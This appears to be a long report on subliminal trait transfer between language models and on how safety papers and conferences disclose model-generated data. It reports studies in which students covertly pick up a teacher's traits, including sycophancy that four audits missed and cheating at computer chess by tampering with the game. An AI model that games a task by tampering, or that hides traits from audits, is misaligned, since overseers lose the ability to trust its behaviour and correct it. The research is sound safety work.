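Gisler and colleagues tried to remove the hints by fixing the meaning of the text in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love dolphins, paraphrased them, and a judge model discarded paraphrases that were unfaithful to the original. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The gain was 11 points for eagles and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

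The researchers also used sentences that insulted dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A second judge model flagged only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. People inspected those but not the rest, so some faint hint in the wording may have survived. Even so, someone checking those insults for signs of a preference for dolphins would almost certainly have approved them.

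Other remedies change the training instead of the text. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, which was at full strength early in training and then faded to zero. Across five open models, the penalty reduced the average increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points when the data were numbers, and from 3.3 to 0.9 when they were written reasoning. Students trained on the reasoning still gained an average of 22.2 points in maths, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers gave less consistent results.

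But the penalty hardly helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, where accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. The student learned the trait more slowly at first and caught up as the penalty faded. Removing the harmful part of each step worked far better, but the researchers had to know which trait they were looking for.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

The most sceptical follow-up is Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with a moderate number of extra weights and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student fine-tuned under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers to questions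 about favourites. When the prompt identified it as Qwen instead, the figure was below 1%.

Their first finding no longer looks like a general limit, because fully fine-tuned models also acquire the trait when trained on up to a million examples with a learning rate suited to each case. The second finding is a good reason to doubt that a trait would show up reliably in ordinary use, but it also means that tests can miss a trait. Someone who tested that student only under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it had no preference for wolves.

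The effects are often small. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' number experiments, the average change ranged from a slight decrease in the smallest Qwen model to an increase of 9.1 points in the largest, far below the result for GPT-4.1. If the strength of the effect depends on the share of affected examples, a few thousand of them should make very little difference in a large, mixed pretraining corpus, most of which people wrote. Safety datasets are more of a concern, because models wrote every item in some of them and a developer may fine-tune on one such dataset alone.

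Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits to answer another criticism, that a liking for owls is too simple to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. The table gives their strongest results.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answers to general requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Replying in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a man's name |
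| Cheating at computer chess | Numbers | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The chess result is the closest to a real safety problem. The model can beat its opponent, a chess program, only by tampering with the game, and when teachers did not cheat, their students cheated in at most 7.3% of games. However, the chess students and the French-speaking ones learned from the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers used only the written numbers for the French trait, they needed 50 times as many examples, and the trait's rate peaked at 17.0% before dropping to 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training. There is therefore most reason for concern when a company distils its own models, and less when a researcher fine-tunes on someone else's published text.

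Safety researchers have used designs similar to the owl experiment. To get better training answers, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions and then deleted them from the data, as is done with the owl teacher, although their answers displayed the intended behaviour openly. In the August 2026 study of automated researchers, most methods trained a small model on its own answers, so teacher and student had the same weights. Nobody has shown that a harmful trait spread by accident in either case, but reading the examples could not have ruled it out. A developer would need to know how the data was made to judge the risk.

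### What a dataset's record has to name

The owl teacher and the neutral teacher were the same model, so a record naming only "GPT-4.1" would not have distinguished their datasets. A useful record therefore has to include the system prompt as well as the model's name and version. It must also describe any later fine-tuning, which made the misaligned teacher different from an ordinary GPT-4.1.

Disclosure has to cover more than the model that first wrote the text. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote the original sentences, but the preference came from the model that paraphrased them, so a record naming only Claude would have led an investigator to the wrong model. Judges may matter too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored a student's answers, and the student sometimes acquired the preference through the scores alone. The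 researchers detected no transfer when the judge was a different model with the same preference. Many safety datasets pass through judge models that discard or rewrite examples, and those choices could conceivably carry a signal, although the experiment tested only scores used as rewards.

The simplest way for a developer to use such a record is to choose a student from a different family, which prevents most of the transfer that researchers have observed. The developer can also test the generating model directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, instead of searching its output for signs of a trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for related animals, cities or colours tend to shift along with the teacher's own, so testers should also check for traits related to the one they suspect. If someone later discovers a fault in a generating model, people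 can use the record to find the datasets it wrote.

The record matters most when tests of the finished student miss a trait. Madl trained a student on a sycophantic teacher's outputs after masking the words that signal agreement or correction. The student showed about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four kinds of audit missed it. Madl concludes that controlling the training process protects against such behaviour better than any check on the finished model. Cloud and colleagues, quoted in Live Science, likewise wrote that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data".

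Companies rarely publish enough about their models' origins for outsiders to tell which ones share starting weights, and model names are not a reliable guide. A researcher who knows which model wrote a dataset can ask its developer, or avoid training that company's models on it. The model that generated HaloGuard's English records is unnamed, so users of those records can do neither.

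## ThinkSafe and other safety papers: what authors say about the models they used

Authors rarely put all the information about the models they used in one place. An AI-use statement may cover only the writing, while the methods section names the model that generated the data and an appendix gives the instructions for that model. Four safety papers divide this information very differently.

### ThinkSafe: a statement in three parts

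*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) aims to make reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, safer without making them worse at maths. Other researchers had trained such models on refusals from a larger model, but in ThinkSafe the model writes its own. The researchers put an instruction before harmful requests, but not harmless ones: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A classifier, Llama-Guard-3, then discards any response it labels unsafe, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction deleted, much as in the owl experiment. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful replies on one benchmark fell from 38.2% to 9.6%.

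The appendix on "LLM Usage" covers the models studied, the models that generated data, and writing assistants separately. It gives exact names and sizes for the first two groups, and anyone can download those models. It also states that no commercial model supplied training data, labels or grades. The writing assistants corrected grammar, formatted the paper and reworded sentences. Lee and colleagues also list tasks they did not use assistants for, including ideas, proofs, experimental design and figures. Such a list is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether an author didn't do something or just didn't mention it. But the appendix doesn't name the assistants or state whether they were used for coding.

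Elsewhere, the paper gives the instruction, the sampling settings and the rejection rates. Lee and colleagues tried four wordings of the instruction on their smallest model, and the two that asked it to analyse the risk or the user's intent produced noticeably less safe models than a plain order to refuse.

Llama-Guard-3 discarded 12.86% of the smallest DeepSeek model's responses to harmful requests but only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's. Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction. They sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely with probability *p* is kept with probability *p*⁵, which is 77% when *p* is 0.95 and 3% when *p* is 0.5. The remaining data therefore consists mostly of requests that the model already handles well. Training on it raised Qwen3-8B's average failure rate on the safety tests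 from 19.6% to 21.3%. With the instruction, the rate fell to 4.5%.

Lee and colleagues describe no human check of the responses. Llama-Guard-3 filtered the training examples and also scored three of the four safety tests, so if it consistently misses one kind of harm, the results won't show it. Using another classifier as the filter hardly changed the scores, which is reassuring about the filter, but Llama-Guard-3 still did the scoring.

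A reader of the statement alone would miss two gaps in it. The statement lists Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the paper also reports experiments with the 14 and 32 billion versions. The assurance that no commercial model generated the training data is true only of the responses. The requests come from the SafeChain dataset, which took them from another dataset, WildJailbreak, whose makers had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues didn't generate the requests themselves, and probably didn't think of the statement as covering them, but the requests are still part of the training data.

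### HiveTraceGuard-Pro: counting the rows

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small classifier that flags unsafe requests and replies in Russian and English. Of the 464,092 examples in its training data, 5,300 (1.14%) contain text that the team generated with language models. The appendix gives the full names of the three models used, the software that ran them and the sampling settings, but it gives the level of compression for only two of them.

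The harmful text came from two modified Qwen models with "Uncensored" in their names. A group that can't get a laboratory's helpful-only model can evidently use models like these instead, at least for short messages of this kind.

The team fixed each label before generating the text. An automatic validator then checked each message without regard to its intended label and rejected refusals, empty outputs and anything that didn't fit. People revised the rejected messages and ran them through the validator again. This is a more direct human contribution than ThinkSafe describes, but the account leaves out the instructions, the type of validator and the number of rejections. A 2% rejection rate would mean that a model wrote almost all of the 5,300 rows, while a 60% rate would mean that people rewrote much of the text.

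Even so, the details are enough to suggest a problem. In one block of 600 role-play replies, an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones and a different, much smaller model wrote the harmless ones. A classifier could learn to tell the two models' styles apart rather than what is harmful. The team had guarded against a similar shortcut by using most of its role-play templates with both labels. On a test set the team kept untouched until the end, the classifier wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, all of them role-play. Oblakov and colleagues suspect that the cause was the replies' unfamiliar style. The mismatched generators are another possible cause, though 600 rows are a tiny part of the data. Having one model write both kinds of reply would be an easy way to test this.

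The 1.14% covers only text that the team generated. Roughly 38,000 more rows came from outside datasets with a "synthetic" tag but no record of which models wrote them. Including these raises the share to about 9.3%. A further 47,421 rows are existing examples that a program disguised, for instance by swapping letters for symbols, and 19,398 are harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreak templates. These rows keep the labels of the originals, including any mistakes.

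Even 9.3% is probably too low. The table of sources lists a Russian version of Alpaca and UltraChat as "real" data, but an OpenAI model wrote the original Alpaca answers and ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat conversations. Readers who don't know the history of these two datasets will take the word "real" at face value. The same table includes an in-house collection of synthetic safe replies, but the account of the 5,300 rows doesn't explain how the team made that collection.

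### No Safe Dose: the assistants but not the data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections of up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share of unsafe ones. As that share increased from 0% to 9.6%, unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 26.4% of the model's output on a set of mostly adversarial prompts.

According to their short statement on AI use, language models polished the text and helped to write it, wrote some of the code, and submitted the jobs that ran the experiments. The researchers did the rest, including the references, and "meticulously verified" the code. Disclosing the job submission is helpful because an assistant that starts a run with the wrong folder of pictures ruins that run without leaving any sign in the paper. But the statement doesn't give the models' names or versions, so readers can't look up what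 these assistants tend to get wrong.

It also leaves out the models that made the data, which are named only in the methods section and the supplement. Image generators such as FLUX and Midjourney made the training pictures in the main experiments, and Google's Gemini rewrote some of the captions. LlavaGuard, a classifier that several of the same researchers had built, labeled which pictures were unsafe, so the quantity that the whole study varies is based on a model's labels.

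A different classifier would have given very different numbers, so the classifier's name matters far more to these results than the name of whatever tool polished the introduction. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of the training pictures and LlamaGuard-3 flagged 12.76%. Friedrich and colleagues dealt with this well by removing every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged and training again. After that, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. According to all four classifiers, models trained on more unsafe pictures also produced more of them.

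At the end of the statement, the authors say they checked all results by hand. A table in the supplement casts some doubt on this. For each of two training datasets, the team trained five models with different random seeds and had each model generate images with five seeds, which gives a grid of 25 rates. In both grids, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers in the same order. The row should show one model's results with five image seeds, and the column should show five models' results with one image seed. Independent measurements would almost never match like this, so results were probably copied into the wrong cells.

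The error would affect the estimate of how much the rates vary by chance, but not the main finding, because a separate repeat of the training gave nearly the same rates. Readers can't tell whether a person or an assistant made the mistake, and "manually verified" could mean anything from rerunning the analysis to glancing at a table.

### Deep Ignorance: methods without a statement

The ICLR 2026 version of *Deep Ignorance* has no AI-use statement in its main text, acknowledgements or list of contributions. The list of contributions records which people led the filtering and wrote much of the paper. The methods section names the models that wrote the keyword list and the extra test questions, and an appendix gives the prompt for the questions. *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives more detail about those two tasks than the statement in *No Safe Dose* gives about any task. Readers can't tell from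 the methods whether models also helped with code or prose.

The main text is less clear about the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues write that they trained it on "expert-labeled examples" of risky and general biology, plus general text that a language model had labelled. But a model had rewritten two-thirds of the risky examples. The description is defensible because the labels came from experts, through the original papers, but most readers would assume that scientists had written the text.

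The presence of a disclosure statement is a poor indicator of how well a paper documents its data. Of these four papers, HiveTraceGuard-Pro gives the fullest account of generated text, in its appendix on data sources. Many people who use a dataset never read its paper, which is a good reason to attach the record of generated text to the data.

### Datasheets and Croissant files

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which are documents that answer a standard set of questions about a dataset, including why it exists, what it contains, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, and who maintains it. Another question is whether the contents might offend or frighten people who view them. Two of the researchers behind *No Safe Dose* had co-written a 2022 paper on whether machines could help answer that question for large image collections.

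Gebru and colleagues wrote their datasheet questions before people used language models to write datasets, so authors who generated data with a model have to report it under the collection process. Conscientious authors will do so, but others may answer only "we collected the data automatically", which is true but doesn't tell readers that a language model wrote the data.

A Croissant file holds similar information in machine-readable form. MLCommons, an industry and research group, developed the format. Its core fields include the dataset's name, licence, location and file structure, and an extension adds fields for responsible AI. In the 2024 version of that extension, authors can use "data collection" to describe a model that generated data, "machine annotation tools" to list one that labelled data, and the preprocessing field to describe filters. These fields accept any text, so "GPT-4"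 is as valid an entry as a full version number with the prompt.

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, made Croissant files compulsory for new datasets in its Evaluations and Datasets track. The organisers rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file and asked reviewers to report any others. Reviewers also received an automated report on whether each file's links worked, its hosting platform was valid, and its core and responsible-AI fields were present.

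A program can find an empty field this way, but it can't tell whether an entry is true. If the HiveTrace team had submitted its corpus, the report would not have flagged the description of Alpaca as "real". NeurIPS therefore tells reviewers to use their own judgement and to consider, for example, limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Its examples don't include synthetic origin, so a reviewer who worked only from that list could approve a dataset without asking what wrote it, unless the authors had mentioned this under limitations.

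Under the guidelines, reviewers should respond in proportion to the problem. Authors can fix an unclear entry during the discussion period, but a reviewer should report serious gaps to the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, and placeholder text can lead to rejection. Reviewers must also check which claims about AI systems the dataset can support, and under what assumptions. This is probably the most useful question in the guidelines for model-written data. To defend the claim that a dataset measures whether chatbots help stalkers, for example, an author must explain why requests written by a model resemble those of real stalkers.

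The track is stricter with authors whose main contribution is a program that generates data. They must release working code with the submission. Reviewers can then run the program and look at fresh examples instead of relying on those the authors selected.

### Sensitive data under review

Reviewers need to see the data, but some safety data shouldn't be open to everybody. The track allows restricted access in rare cases, where ethics or the public interest requires it and an established, efficient process exists for approving users. Reviewers must be able to get access without asking the lead researcher personally, which protects their anonymity and means that a sceptic doesn't need permission from the person whose work they doubt. Authors can supply access instructions through the conference's review site.

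The guidelines tell reviewers to refer a submission to ethics reviewers if it appears to raise an ethical issue and they don't feel able to judge its seriousness or suggest a remedy. One example is a dataset for testing safeguards on child safety that doesn't seem to have suitable access restrictions. A reviewer should refer it unless they know the field and can propose better restrictions themselves. A benchmark of news articles that includes some racist material needs no referral if the reviewer can explain the problem and suggest a fix.

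The child-safety case is a good choice because releasing the data and withholding it both cause problems. Suppose a dataset for testing classifiers contains realistic messages from adults trying to win a child's trust. Abusers could use the messages as templates if they were published openly, but if they were kept entirely private, nobody else could check whether a classifier's good score came from realistic examples or crude ones. The right access rule depends on who the users are and how the host checks them, which child-protection specialists understand much better than most reviewers.

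Restricted access also can't solve every case. Friedrich and colleagues point out that they could not legally train or test on images of child sexual abuse. Their definition of "unsafe" therefore excludes such material, and their results don't show how often any model produces it.

### Who may train on a model's output

Which licence or terms apply also depends on which model generated the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally forbidden customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. It is debatable whether a safety classifier counts as a competing model, though OpenAI offers a moderation classifier of its own. A benchmark meant only for testing is less likely to breach these terms, unless someone trains a model on it.

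Licences for open models can also set conditions on the use of their output. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict how people use its output. Meta's licence for recent Llama models allows developers to train other models on Llama's output, but they must start the name of any such model they distribute with "Llama". Nobody seems to have settled whether the naming rule applies when a Llama model only chooses the examples, as Llama-Guard-3 did in ThinkSafe. Terms also change, so a record should include the date the authors read them.

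Lee and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using openly released models for everything except help with writing. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's case is harder because its rows have 19,551 different source tags. The team checked licences by group, accepting groups of sources with permissive licences and excluding those with non-commercial, share-alike or undeclared ones. It acknowledges that each source's exact licence still needs to be audited, but it released the classifier under Apache 2.0 with a note that this doesn't change the licences of the underlying data.

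Checking each dataset's licence may not reveal every restriction on its use. The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca limited it to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competing ones. Other people cleaned and translated the data and published their own copies. Whoever uploads a copy chooses its licence label, and a permissive label doesn't remove the conditions on the text. To find the original restriction, a developer has to trace the data back to the model that generated it.

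### How much to release

The strongest argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes authors miss, such as the reversed answer keys in Anthropic's early model-written questions. But a public collection of harmful examples may help people do harm. Which matters more depends on what the examples contain and whether they are already public.

ThinkSafe is an easy case because the harmful requests were public before the project began, and the new material consists of refusals and answers to harmless questions. Lee and colleagues released the data, code and trained additions to the models under research licences. They acknowledge that someone could reverse the instruction to generate harmful answers, but many of these models already answer harmful requests without that change.

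Oblakov and colleagues released their classifier but not the training data, test sets or evaluation code, so readers have to rely on the authors to be candid about problems with the results, as they were about a Russian test. The classifier missed only four of the 4,417 attacks in that test, but the authors found that at least 27.1% of the test overlapped with their training data and warned readers not to treat the score as independent evidence. Nobody outside the team could have discovered the overlap.

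Danger is a weak reason for withholding all of this corpus, since much of it comes from public datasets, including one of Anthropic's collections of red-team attempts. The team could publish a table of each row's source, generator and label, without the text. It could also release the harmless half of each matched pair. Outsiders could then measure how much of the data came from models and check for mismatched generators. The company might have commercial reasons for keeping the rest private, but publishing the table wouldn't conflict with them.

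Partial secrecy can also be ineffective. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro paper omits one of the policy categories the classifier was built around and prints a placeholder for it in the instructions. But the downloadable model comes with the full instructions, so anyone can read the missing category there.

Friedrich and colleagues took a middle course, offering their models, generated pictures and safety labels to researchers who apply for access and accept a strict licence. Before publication, they also let the providers of the image models they had tested see the results and respond. An access form won't stop someone determined to lie, and the host can't recall a downloaded copy. That risk seems acceptable for pictures like those people can already make with open image generators, but it would not be for working instructions on chemical weapons. Access to such instructions should go little further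 than inspection by a few cleared specialists.

### A record for a small dataset

Much of the information missing from these papers would fit on one page. The following record uses invented model names and describes an invented dataset of 1,400 requests in 700 pairs. In each pair, one request asks a chatbot for help with a rental scam, and the other is an honest question from a tenant or landlord.

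| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether a chatbot refuses to help with rental scams and still answers honest questions about renting. Not suitable for estimating how common such scams are. |
| Who wrote the text | Two researchers wrote 60 pairs. Heron-8B wrote the other 640, both halves of each. |
| Generator | Heron-8B, version 2.1, with no further training, run in May 2026 at temperature 0.9. |
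| Instructions | Full prompt attached, including the system prompt. Each run showed the model five of the human-written pairs. |
| Filter | Plover-12B, version 1.0, read 1,000 generated pairs and rejected 310. A script then removed 50 duplicates. Rejected pairs kept in a separate file. |
| Human checks | Both researchers read 200 of the 640 generated pairs, chosen at random, and corrected 6 wrong labels. They also read 50 of the 310 rejected pairs and found 12 that were fine. |
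| Known faults | Nine of those 12 concerned student housing, so the dataset probably has too few examples on that subject. |
| Licences | Heron-8B's licence allows training on its output. Plover-12B's allows it with attribution. Both read on 4 May 2026. |
| Access | All requests are public. Chatbots' answers to the scam requests are available to approved researchers through the host's standard process. |
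| Other AI help | A coding assistant, Wren 3, wrote the script that removes duplicates. One researcher tested it on 20 pairs. |

Six wrong labels in 200 is 3%, so about 13 of the 440 generated pairs that nobody read are probably wrong too. That error rate is tolerable when comparing a chatbot that fails 5% of the time with one that fails 30%, but too high to distinguish two that fail 1% and 2% of the time. The check on rejected pairs suggests that Plover-12B rejected about 74 good ones, and it shows which subject was affected. The generator entry also helps developers who want to avoid passing on traits from Heron-8B.

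In a Croissant file, the generator and its instructions would go under data collection, Plover-12B under preprocessing, and the shortage of student housing under limitations. The authors would probably need an hour to fill it in. Reading the pairs for the human checks would take each researcher a little over eight hours, at two minutes a pair.

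## ICLR and NeurIPS: two rules on disclosure by authors

What authors put in an AI-use statement depends partly on where they submit the paper. ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave authors instructions for 2026 that differed enough that the same paper could need a disclosure at one but not the other.

### Any use, or only what matters to the method

In August 2025, the organisers of ICLR 2026 announced that authors had to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. They based this rule on ICLR's code of ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge every contribution to their work. Their examples of use included improving grammar, drafting whole sections, writing code and analysing results. Even if a model produced an entire piece of research, a person had to sign it and take responsibility for it. Authors who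 broke the rule risked desk rejection, meaning rejection without full peer review.

NeurIPS was more concerned with whether other researchers could follow the method. Under its 2025 rule, authors had to describe a model in the experimental setup if it was an "important, original, or non-standard component" of their approach. They didn't have to report help with spelling or grammar. In an FAQ, the organisers extended the exemption to writing and formatting, provided the model did not affect the core method, rigour or originality of the research. They asked authors to report such help in a separate survey instead. For 2026, NeurIPS added agents to the rule and "basic code assistance" to the exemptions. It has a separate rule for position papers.

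Suppose that the researchers in the invented study of harmful chatbot replies used models for four tasks:

| What the model did | ICLR 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar | Disclose | No need |
| Drafted the section on earlier research | Disclose | Probably no need |
| Wrote the 2,000 test requests | Disclose | Describe in the experimental setup |
| Labelled the replies | Disclose | Describe, because the result depends on the labels |

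The 2026 handbook exempts help with editing but doesn't mention text that a model writes from scratch, so it is unclear whether researchers must disclose drafting. Whether they must disclose labelling depends on what the labels are for. In the invented study, the 12% result comes directly from the labels, so the labeller is important however common such labelling has become. If a model had only removed unusable requests beforehand, the researchers could reasonably have called it a standard tool and left it out. But *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filter can change a dataset greatly. NeurIPS also expects enough information for others to reproduce the results, so a careful author would describe the filter.

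ICLR's 2026 rule was easier to apply, since nobody had to decide which uses were important. It also made a missing disclosure more informative. If authors obeyed the rule, a paper without a disclosure was written without a language model, whereas at NeurIPS somebody may have used one in an exempt way. The drawback of disclosing everything is that readers have to get through many sentences about grammar to find the few about uses that affect a result. The ICLR organisers also did not tell authors to name the model, include the instructions they gave it or describe any checks.

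Authors were unsure how strictly ICLR would apply the words "any use". A forum post, *ICLR 2026*, warned that omitting the statement risked automatic rejection, even if a model had only fixed a few grammar errors. *Paper Copilot* (2025), a study of peer review at AI conferences, includes an AI-use statement written for a similar rule. The statement takes the threat of rejection to apply only to "significant use".

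The milder reading was closer to what happened in practice. ICLR (2025) announced in November that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use, but only after an area chair had found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. In a review of the process, ICLR (2026) reported 779 desk rejections among 19,525 submissions but did not say whether any were for a missing disclosure. Its checks on papers relied largely on finding references to nonexistent publications, so an author who hid a model's help but checked the references was unlikely to be caught. The number of authors who did this is unknown. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), a detection company estimated that 9% of the submitted papers were more than half AI text, but some of those authors may have disclosed it.

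### The rules of the professional societies

Mohapatra and Pruthi looked up the rules of 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had one on disclosing AI use. Of these, 29 borrow closely from a professional society. 21 draw on the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), seven on the engineering society IEEE and three on the computational linguistics society ACL, with two conferences drawing on both ACM and IEEE. The 30 they list without a rule include ICML, which had banned generated text in 2023, and AAAI's 2026 conference, although AAAI, a society for artificial intelligence, has a rule itself.

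The societies introduced their rules in early 2023 and have revised them little since, although the tools are now very different. AAAI and IEEE tell authors to disclose any use but give little guidance on when or where to do so. None of the four societies specifies which details a disclosure must contain.

The ACM instead offers a sample sentence disclosing that ChatGPT generated sections of the work, including "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." (quoted in ACM RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*). An author who copied this word for word would technically have disclosed a generated dataset, but readers couldn't tell whether a model wrote all the data or tidied one table.

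ACL Rolling Review, the review system shared by ACL conferences, gives more detailed guidance. Authors need not report using a proofreading tool or predictive keyboard. They must disclose other help with writing or code in a checklist and give details in the acknowledgements, though they may describe help with code in the file that accompanies the code. Accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

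The ACL Rolling Review checklist covers human labellers in much more detail than models that label data. Researchers who employ people answer five questions, about the instructions they gave, recruitment and pay, consent, ethical approval, and the labellers' backgrounds. Researchers who use a model instead have no equivalent set of questions, only a general one about AI assistants in "research, coding, or writing" and perhaps another about the settings of existing software. Pay and consent are irrelevant to a model, but its instructions affect the labels at least as much as a person's do. A team could therefore publish the instructions it gave to five students but not the prompt it used to have a model label 50,000 replies.

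### What researchers want to know

To find out what readers expect, Mohapatra and Pruthi asked their 109 survey respondents to rate the need to disclose AI help with each of the 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always needed). Respondents rated each task once without being told how closely a person supervised the work, once assuming close supervision and once assuming loose supervision.

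Generating synthetic datasets scored highest. Proposing hypotheses averaged 3.54, cleaning and reformatting a dataset 3.24, creating or editing code 2.96, and finding relevant literature 2.46. The mean across all tasks was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed".

Loose supervision raised the ratings by about half a point on average, and close supervision lowered them by nearly as much. The distinction is sensible but hard to put into a conference rule, because authors would have to judge their own supervision, and those who barely looked at a model's output have the most reason to exaggerate how closely they checked it.

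The survey is a weak basis for field-wide rules. Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited through professional networks, university mailing lists and departments, and they acknowledge that people who chose to answer probably already had opinions about disclosure. Of the 109 respondents, 104 worked at universities and three in industry. Seventy had at most three years of research experience, and 56 had been reviewing papers for less than a year. Most worked in India or the United States. A wider sample might care less about disclosure, and people who maintain large datasets might care about different details.

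Of the respondents, 71% also wanted a statement to include a declaration of responsibility, and 62% wanted an account of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted authors to name the model. Knowing which model was used can matter a great deal for a dataset, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed, though it hardly matters for help with grammar.

### What authors disclosed

Mohapatra and Pruthi compared these expectations with 12,577 statements from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 1,290 from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's conferences. The statements came from 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

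The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that ICLR's rule worked better. The ICLR figure covers every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and counts statements in which authors denied using a model. For the EMNLP figure, the researchers left out authors who answered in the checklist that they had not used AI. The other 36% of ICLR papers didn't necessarily break the rule, because in 2026 an author who hadn't used a model had nothing to disclose.

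| Task | Need for disclosure, out of 5 | Statements at ICLR 2026 | Statements at EMNLP 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic datasets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing the paper | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed AI help with editing and code, the uses readers least wanted to know about. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that these uses may be more common than others and also more acceptable, so authors are more willing to mention them. The ICLR rule probably contributed too, because it applied to any use, and almost everyone who uses a language model for a paper uses it on the text.

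### Why 2.1% does not measure concealment

The way Mohapatra and Pruthi collected the statements excludes much of the evidence about whether authors disclose that a model made their data, so the first row of the table doesn't show that many hide it. They instructed Google's Gemini to look in each ICLR paper for a section about preparing the manuscript, and to ignore uses of models that appeared only in the methods or experiments. Their instructions for EMNLP papers give "we used GPT-4 to generate our dataset" as an example of a sentence that does not count without a separate statement about the manuscript. A team that described its generator in the experimental setup, as NeurIPS recommends, could have disclosed everything a reader needed and still not be counted in the 2.1%.

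The total number of papers that used generated data is also unknown, so the percentage can't show how many authors did not disclose it. At ICLR, 2.1% is about 264 statements. If 3% of the 12,577 papers had used generated data, about 70% of those papers would have mentioned it in the statement. If 20% had used it, only about 10% would have mentioned it.

The total is hard to establish because researchers use the term "synthetic data" in different ways. *Position* (2026), a paper about privacy claims for synthetic data, measures how often papers at major machine-learning conferences use such data. It separates deliberately constructed datasets from weaker forms, such as real examples labeled by a model. A safety benchmark with human-written requests and model-written labels would count as synthetic under a broad definition but not a narrow one.

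The labels on the statements add a smaller uncertainty. Gemini's labels matched those of the human readers about as well as the readers' labels matched one another (average scores of 90.6% and 88.8%), which is good enough for common tasks. But the readers checked only 100 statements, and about two of those would have mentioned synthetic data, which is too few to show how often Gemini missed it. Mohapatra and Pruthi also warn of errors in the rare categories.

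The survey question doesn't match the count either. Respondents rated how necessary it was to disclose a task, but not whether the disclosure had to be in the AI-use statement. Someone who gave synthetic data a 5 might be satisfied with a paragraph in the methods section.

The figure does show that readers can't rely on AI-use statements to find model-made data. Authors could fix this with one extra sentence. The statement in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) first discloses that AI generated synthetic reviews for the research, and refers readers to the paper for details. It then separately lists help with language, organisation and code. Somebody who reads only the statement still learns that a model made some of the data.

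### Statements made only to comply

In the survey, 71% of respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones. ICLR holds authors responsible for everything in their papers whether or not they declare it, so these low figures matter less than they seem to. Readers would learn more from an account of what someone checked than from a declaration of responsibility.

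Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. According to the statement, a language model helped with rephrasing, grammar and flow but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and the authors remain fully responsible. The papers didn't share authors, as the researchers had suspected they might. The detection tool Pangram classed the statement as AI-generated.

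The text may well be true of many of those papers, since help with language is by far the most common use. But 95 teams can't each have arrived at the same wording by thinking about what they had done. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that such statements are performative, meaning that authors include them to satisfy the rule rather than to inform anyone. They counted only exact copies, so 95 is a minimum that leaves out any lightly reworded versions.

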